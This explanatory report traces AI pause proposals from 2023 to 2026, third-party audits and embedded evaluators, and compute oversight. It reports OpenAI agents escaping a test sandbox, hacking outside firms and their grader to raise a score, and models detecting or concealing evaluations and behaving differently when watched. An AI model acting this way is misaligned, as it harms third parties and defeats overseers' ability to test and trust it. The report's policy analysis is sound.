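The public liked the idea much better than the senators did. In early April the polling company YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". About 41% supported it strongly and 28% somewhat, while 13% opposed it and the rest were unsure.

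That wording probably increased support for a pause, because it included a reason for the pause and mentioned prominent supporters but included no argument against it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a different question that spring and estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it. In July, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up.

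In each poll, a majority favored slowing down, but many respondents had probably never thought about the question before. The polls do not show how much respondents would give up for a pause, or whether the issue would affect how they voted.

### What the laboratories did in the six months

OpenAI came closest to doing what FLI had asked, though not because of the letter. In June 2023 Altman repeated that the company had a lot of work to do before it could start on GPT-5, and in November he told the *Financial Times* that work on GPT-5 had begun. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept improving and selling GPT-4, which FLI would have allowed.

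Google was training a rival to GPT-4 called Gemini. It merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, announced in May that Gemini was in training, and released the first versions in December. Epoch later estimated that the largest version, Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A pause based on training compute would therefore very likely have interrupted Gemini's training. This counts against the view, common in the effective altruists' debate that September, that six months was too short to stop anything.

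Elon Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter he signed. He announced it in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. The first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so Musk did not break the letter's terms, but he added another competitor to a race that the letter had described as out of control. Anthropic was also trying to catch up. In April, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which the company planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available.

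Max Tegmark told the *Guardian* in September that many executives had privately said they wanted to pause, but that competition prevented any company from stopping alone. He still considered the letter a success because it had made public worry about AI respectable. His explanation for the lack of a pause fits the laboratories' incentives, but it rests on private conversations and is also the one executives would most like people to believe. Google's behaviour in 2023 is equally consistent with simply wanting to catch up with OpenAI.

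### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI made a larger demand on 22 October 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably.

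More than 100,000 people had signed the statement by the end of the year. They included Yoshua Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, as well as people who agree on little else: Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. FLI published a poll alongside the statement in which 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should either never be built or not be built until it was proven safe and controllable.

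The statement fixes one fault of the 2023 letter, which never made clear what would end the pause, but it makes it even harder to tell which training runs are covered. A developer can at least estimate before training whether a model will use more compute than GPT-4, but nobody can say in advance exactly which training run will produce a superintelligence. FLI also gave no method of enforcement. The statement declares what people oppose, but a legislator would have to supply almost everything else needed to write it into law.

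### The companies ask for a brake

The next public calls came from inside the industry and concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, and that its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic warned that people might lose control of AI systems that could build their successors entirely by themselves.

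Anthropic wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and promised research on the systems that a credible pause would need. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported this as a call for an industry-wide pause, which is more than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic also said that several well-funded laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree, a demanding condition quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*.

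FLI welcomed the post. In its *Statement* (2026), it recalled that its own letter "was not heeded", and Anthony Aguirre, by then its president, said the companies' change of mind "should give everyone hope".

The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies how states and companies govern the internet, thought a pause was no more workable than it had been in 2023. It argued that the United States, China and other powers would not trust each other enough to stop or to let rivals inspect their computers. It also argued that nobody could force a large country to comply, even if inspectors caught it cheating, and that a working pause would require surveillance of computing worldwide.

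The argument about force is weaker, since quick detection can deter states from cheating much as it can deter laboratories. The argument about inspection is harder to answer, because a country would have to expose some of its most valuable technology before it got anything in return. Anthropic's research might make inspections less intrusive, but governments would still have to agree to them.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short petition asking the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The petition had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later passed 1,200.

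Nobody from OpenAI had signed FLI's letter when it came out in March 2023. The signatories of the 2026 petition include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, along with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. But the petition is also much easier to sign than the 2023 letter, because it asks the government to help create a way to slow AI development and leaves open whether anyone should use it.

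An accident gave the petition much of its force. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a test of hacking skills. Altman said the incident had made OpenAI pause its own training. In August the company said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

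### Amodei's case for slowing down

The most detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), came on 12 September. It called on the industry to increase the capabilities of its models more slowly. Three days earlier, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had publicly resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

He linked to FLI's 2023 letter and wrote that a pause "made little sense back then". He argued that researchers would have had little to do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and could not deceive, cheat or hack to any serious extent. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong, so an extra year or two would be far more valuable now.

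Nora Belrose and others had made a similar argument in 2023. It is a good argument about technical research, but much less convincing about everything else FLI wanted to do with the time. Laboratories could have written shared safety protocols, and governments could have worked out how to inspect a data centre, without a model capable of hacking. In July 2026 Amodei himself signed a petition that said the world still "lacks" these tools. Three years of work might have produced them, though a six-month pause might not have.

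Two things had changed Amodei's mind, the first of which was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. If unchecked, this acceleration could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, tried to hack the program that was grading them, and sacrificed individual agents for the good of the group. The damage was small, and Amodei said milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. But he worried that a more capable swarm behaving the same way would be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and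 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The date is his own guess, but the break-in is a real example of agents pursuing a goal in ways their developer did not want, and FLI had no example on that scale in 2023.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, so that outsiders can check its promises. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
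2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". They would need the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law.
3. The United States and its allies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei ranked the possible international agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Common tests before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. However, research is harder to monitor than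 missiles, and a country that secretly broke a speed limit could gain a lead that an extra missile would not provide.

### Supporters, opponents and the White House

Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. He later wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that American competition did not justify recklessness (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the plan within hours (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026).

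Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that customers do not want agents that disobey them, so companies already have a strong reason to prevent disobedience. Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking other companies to do the same. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, similarly said that companies should pause if they find a product unsafe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

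Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice and suffer from, but not for the summer's break-in, when OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, to companies that had not chosen to use them. Market pressure also gives a laboratory little reason to worry about accidents that mostly harm others.

Other critics distrusted Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the plan would stop open-source development and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself. People had suspected Musk in 2023 of wanting to delay OpenAI while he caught up, and they now suspected Amodei of wanting to keep Anthropic ahead. A slowdown that preserved Anthropic's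 lead would benefit the company. That is a good reason to have a government set the limits, as Amodei also wanted, but it does not show that he is wrong about the danger.

President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown on 13 September. He told reporters that there could be guardrails, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". In *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, Stanciuc (2026) observed that the companies asking to slow down were building most of the models Trump wanted to win with.

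On 29 September, Trump gathered technology leaders at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page, deliberately light document. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called the accord "a start".

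The accord adopted part of Amodei's first step but did not impose a slowdown, so Meta and Nvidia could sign it two weeks after their chief executives had argued against slowing down. In a small move towards his third step, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help in an emergency but does not limit what either country builds.

### The November speed limit

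Amodei turned his plan into an outline for a federal law on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers would examine the models and could block both release and internal training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The other two parts deal directly with pace. One would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The other would bar a company from crossing certain capability thresholds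 unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Parekh reports that Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted only 14 days for itself, as an experiment. During those 14 days, its researchers may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. They can still use the previous model for that.

The wait therefore delays the company's research by less than its full length. Suppose research would go *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *w* days, the company does as much research with the old model as it could have done in *w*/*s* days with the new one, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait causes a delay of seven days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days causes a delay of 30 to 45.

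The limit would matter far more if AI began to produce new generations of models quickly. A 14-day wait would barely affect a company that releases a major model every six months, but it would become the main delay if AI cut that interval to a week. The table shows the maximum number of generations a company could complete in a year if each new model had to wait before helping to build the next.

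| Waiting period | Maximum generations per year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Anthropic's own wait would therefore do very little to prevent the runaway process that Amodei describes, since it would still allow 26 generations in a year, far faster than anything so far. The proposed legal wait is a real limit, but it would depend on someone deciding which models are "significantly more capable", and a company could try to avoid it by releasing many small improvements.

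Häggström (2026) harshly criticized the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and judged that Anthropic was offering to slow to 85 when it needed to stop.

Anthropic did make some larger sacrifices. It postponed the main training of its next model from November until January at the earliest, moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety and security work, and held back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Although Amodei rejects pausing, the postponement is a pause in training of at least six weeks. This pause and OpenAI's interruption in the summer show that a laboratory can stop alone for a short time, but neither company has tried to stop for long enough to fall behind its competitors.

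Competition with China is the harder limit on a pause. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he also thinks that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could not take two extra years without losing that lead, unless China slowed down too or tighter export controls held it back. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then slowly.

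The main disagreement here is over how long the safety work will take. Amodei's combination of modest delays and export controls might provide most of the time needed if a year or two is enough, but if the work takes ten years, only an international agreement would provide enough. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate this.

### The demands of 2023 and 2026

FLI's letter and Amodei's two essays both start from the fear that competition is pushing companies to build systems they cannot control, but they propose mostly different remedies.

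| | FLI's letter, March 2023 | Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | Stop training the most powerful models | Keep training, but improve capabilities more slowly |
| What it covers | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Frontier companies, with thresholds based on capability |
| Duration | At least six months | Lasting rules, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model may help build the next |
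| Use of the time | Write shared safety protocols | Study and safeguard current models |
| Test for going ahead | Safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Safety and security keep up with capability |
| Who checks | Outside experts, with no details of access | Evaluators inside companies, and government or licensed testers |
| If companies refuse | A government moratorium | A law under which testers can block training and release |
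| China | Not mentioned | Seek an agreement and keep export controls |

Amodei asks for less than the letter did in the short term, since no company would have to stop at once. In the long term his proposed law could be stricter, because testers could block a dangerous training run in any year, whereas FLI's moratorium might have ended after six months. He also says much more about how to check compliance, which was the letter's largest gap. But his proposal is an outline by the head of one company, and it had not moved beyond discussion in Washington by early December 2026.

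FLI has not adopted his more gradual approach. On 28 September its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

### Has progress slowed?

Progress shows little sign of having slowed so far. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "now everything is happening faster" and that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain". Basu reported that on the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced a wide range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Neither the essay nor the announcement is a measurement of the pace of progress, and Amodei was arguing for a law.

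It is also too early to see the effect of Anthropic's delay. The postponed training run would have begun in November 2026, so the delay could hardly affect the company's products before 2027. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose its lead by waiting that long, but the delay would do little to slow the field if rivals kept going.

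Anthropic's halt to general releases could make progress harder to judge. If companies hold new models back, the public will see fewer of them, which would look like a slowdown even though research inside the laboratories continues. Anthropic's 14-day wait runs from the end of training, not from release, so a model that the public never sees could still help to build the next one.

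## Third-party audits and certification

FLI's 2023 policy paper made independent audits and certification its first recommendation. Since then, the US government has set up a testing institute and two leading companies have agreed to let evaluators into their offices, but no federal law requires an audit of a frontier model. The slower pace that Dario Amodei proposed in 2026 would mean little unless outsiders could check what companies were doing.

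### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted audits for any system that was general-purpose, was trained with a large amount of compute, or was intended for a use likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. A credit-scoring program would meet the last condition because it could discriminate against an ethnic group, a risk the auditor would know to look for. FLI thought general-purpose models needed audits because nobody could list their uses in advance and because they had shown abilities their developers did not expect.

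FLI defined general-purpose systems broadly, as those that could be adapted to a range of distinct tasks, including some they were not trained for. This definition covers GPT-4 as well as many small models that can run on a laptop. FLI also did not specify a compute threshold, so a regulator would have had to narrow the scheme before using it.

Auditors would test each system against a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. FLI wanted these to cover weaponization, and cited OpenAI's account of how GPT-4 might help people obtain weapons. It also wanted tests for unethical behaviour, and gave the example of MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark released six days before the policy paper. In MACHIAVELLI, an AI system plays text adventure games while researchers count how often it seeks power, causes harm or breaks moral rules.

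To get a certificate, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks. It would also have to disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable" and have procedures ready to limit the harm from them. FLI did not say who would decide which risks were tolerable. It also did not name a body to accredit the auditors, though it suggested that international standards organisations could help write the standards.

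FLI took the idea from the "conformity assessment" in the European Union's draft AI Act, but asked for considerably more than that scheme required. European law already used conformity assessments for products such as medical devices. Under the draft Act, the maker of a high-risk AI system would have to confirm, usually by following published technical standards, that the system met the law's requirements before it went on the market and again after any substantial change. The European Commission's original draft of 2021 let most makers do this themselves, and only some systems needed a check by a "notified body", an independent organisation approved by a national government. That draft also had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

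The United States had only the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary risk framework, which lets a company reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. Accepting a risk is reasonable when the company bears the loss itself, as when a shop decides that some theft is cheaper than more guards. As FLI had objected, it is not reasonable when the risk falls mainly on other people. Certification would at least require someone other than the developer to agree that the risk is acceptable.

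### One model from application to certificate

Suppose a company called Larch has trained a general-purpose model and wants to sell access to it. FLI described its scheme in only a few sentences, so parts of this example are guesses.

Larch first needs an auditor. In most industries the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that refuses certificates may lose business to a more lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and many of the top grades proved worthless. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would remove most of the conflict of interest, as long as Larch could not pick its own auditor.

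The auditor then has to choose the tests, and there is no settled list. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even a good test gives limited assurance about rare failures. If a model fails at a rate *r*, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. An auditor who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the model might still fail once in every 1,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that would be 10,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use.

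How much the auditor learns depends on the access Larch gives it. If the auditor can use only the finished product, the model will refuse dangerous requests, and the auditor cannot tell what the model would do for someone who got past the refusals. Early outside testing often had this weakness. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Google gave outsiders a Gemini model with its safety training in place and did not let them retrain it. OpenAI has since given some testers early models with fewer safeguards and let some read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Larch might refuse such access to protect its trade secrets, and FLI did not say who would settle that dispute.

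The model may also behave better during the audit than afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had written in their reasoning that they might be in a test. It expects more capable models to be better at concealing such speculation.

In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who was supposedly asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

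Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it has not detected the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Larch's auditor could combine sampling with tests, but this problem remains the most serious technical objection to certification, because a certificate is a prediction of how a model will behave outside the test.

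Next, the auditor needs a pass mark. Suppose biology students answer 40% of questions about dangerous laboratory work correctly with a search engine, and 55% with Larch's model. The test measures the difference, but no scientific result determines whether 15 points is too much. The auditor has to weigh a small chance of a very large harm against the model's benefits to everyone else.

Larch responds by adding a filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests in the auditor's tests. Someone must now decide whether the remaining 2% is tolerable. Under the companies' own safety frameworks, developers make that decision themselves, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the answer depends partly on how they plan to deploy the model. FLI's scheme would still allow risks to be accepted on society's behalf, but the auditor would have to agree, and the public would learn what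 risk remained.

Larch gets its certificate and releases the model. A month later the company has an improved version, and someone has to decide whether the change is substantial enough to require a new audit. Larch may also have used the model internally for months before applying for certification. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

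These difficulties are a bigger problem for certification than for auditing, because an audit can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one.

### Washington's inquiry and its testing institute

The Biden administration was already looking into audits when the policy paper appeared on 12 April 2023. The day before, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, had asked the public how audits, assessments and certification could make AI more trustworthy.

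NTIA reached a position fairly close to FLI's. Its March 2024 report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI models and systems where needed. It also called for guidelines for auditors, more funding for testing research and more expertise inside government. But the report was not binding, and NTIA has no power to regulate AI developers.

By then the leading companies had made a weaker promise in the 2023 voluntary commitments. They agreed to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The commitments did not specify who would do the testing or what result a model had to achieve.

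Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. In July 2024, NIST published guidance on generative AI and a draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models, both voluntary for companies.

The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The agreements gave the government something close to the outside tester FLI had wanted, but the institute could only advise, not withhold a certificate or stop a release.

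In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on foreign AI systems and national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements with developers. The change preserved the testing for weaponization that FLI had asked for, but left little room for FLI's other concerns, such as discrimination and people's rights.

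### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to Anthropic, covering its training and safety practices as well as its finished models. He cited the banking industry, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

Anthropic first engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Anthropic had also engaged the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

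The first large product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

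Through its access, METR learned something the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that an unpublished version of Anthropic's report expressed more doubt. In that version, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The difference is small, but a speed limit on AI research would depend on this kind of figure.

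Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing, which is much better than silent censorship.

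Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR should not be considered one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thought METR had too few people for the job, and noted that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. This last point most weakens Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. METR refuses payment, but this addresses only one source of dependence.

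OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked like contract work.

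*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and Mowshowitz's essay give Apollo's terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) gives Transluce's. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
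| Question | How much AI is speeding up the company's research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Whether the company's own tests catch deception and manipulation |
| What the company can redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
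| Other limits on publication | None disclosed | Nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction, because Transluce will examine at least one such model and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the research teams will see them. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce may report the refusals.

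Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access, but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge but deserved credit for voluntarily choosing capable evaluators.

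More contact with staff can also make auditors less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need people more than documents, but he worried that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees become their friends and find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators and giving them a secure income from elsewhere would reduce this risk. Keeping them out of the building would avoid it altogether, but they would learn much less.

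### Audit proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal audit plan is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that they had not yet formally introduced it. The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks and risk reports, and to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to audit them.

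Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would certify these auditors, which would answer the accreditation question FLI left open. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, instead described them as state-licensed. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Audits would take place twice a year. Auditors would get some protection from lawsuits, which would make them easier to recruit but give them less reason to be careful.

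The audits would mainly check whether a company had met the law's transparency requirements. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that a developer would not need government approval before deployment. A company could therefore disclose a risk, follow its own published procedures and release the model anyway, which is close to what FLI disliked about NIST's framework. The draft does define "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so auditors might have some basis for judging whether the safeguards are adequate.

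Illinois's legislature passed its own bill requiring independent audits shortly before the release of the federal draft, which would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further on testing. It would bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, rather than by the private auditors FLI had in mind. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

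Amodei's November outline is closer to FLI's recommendation than the House draft is. It would require tests, by government or licensed testers, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government would have to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model, so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions. The law would also guarantee evaluators access to the companies, which would answer Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can withdraw that access. Amodei does not specify the standard a model must meet to pass, and neither did FLI in 2023.

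As of December 2026, independent testing is *in force* in a weaker, voluntary form, through CAISI's agreements with developers and through evaluators whom companies have invited under the White House accord. Mandatory testing is *proposed* in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. FLI's central demand, that an accredited independent auditor certify high-risk systems before they can be deployed, has apparently only been *raised*.

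## Oversight of computing power

FLI's second recommendation would have applied before there was a model to audit, while a company was still trying to get the chips to train one. In October 2023, the US government adopted a weaker version that required companies to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Better training methods have since made training compute a much poorer guide to what a model can do.

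### What FLI wanted

The Future of Life Institute wanted a risk assessment done before anyone got large amounts of computing power. The assessment would include a detailed plan for reducing the risks, cover harm that might arise after other companies built products on the model, and ensure that the laboratory checked who its own customers were.

Larch, the invented company from the certification example, has not yet trained anything and wants to rent 25,000 chips for four months. It would first complete the assessment. The cloud company would verify Larch's identity and refuse the order if the assessment was missing. Government monitors would watch how the data centre used its computers, and the chips' firmware, the software built into them, would alert regulators if anyone started a large training run without authorisation. If Larch bought its chips instead, the seller would have to verify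 its identity.

FLI did not say how many chips counted as a large amount, or what would happen if a developer rented 5,000 chips from each of five companies, so that each company saw only a fairly modest order. Training one model across five sites is possible, though slower because the chips constantly exchange data. Customer checks would catch it only if someone combined the five companies' records.

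In August 2022, several Anthropic employees and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, sent the British government a detailed proposal for monitoring compute, which FLI later cited.

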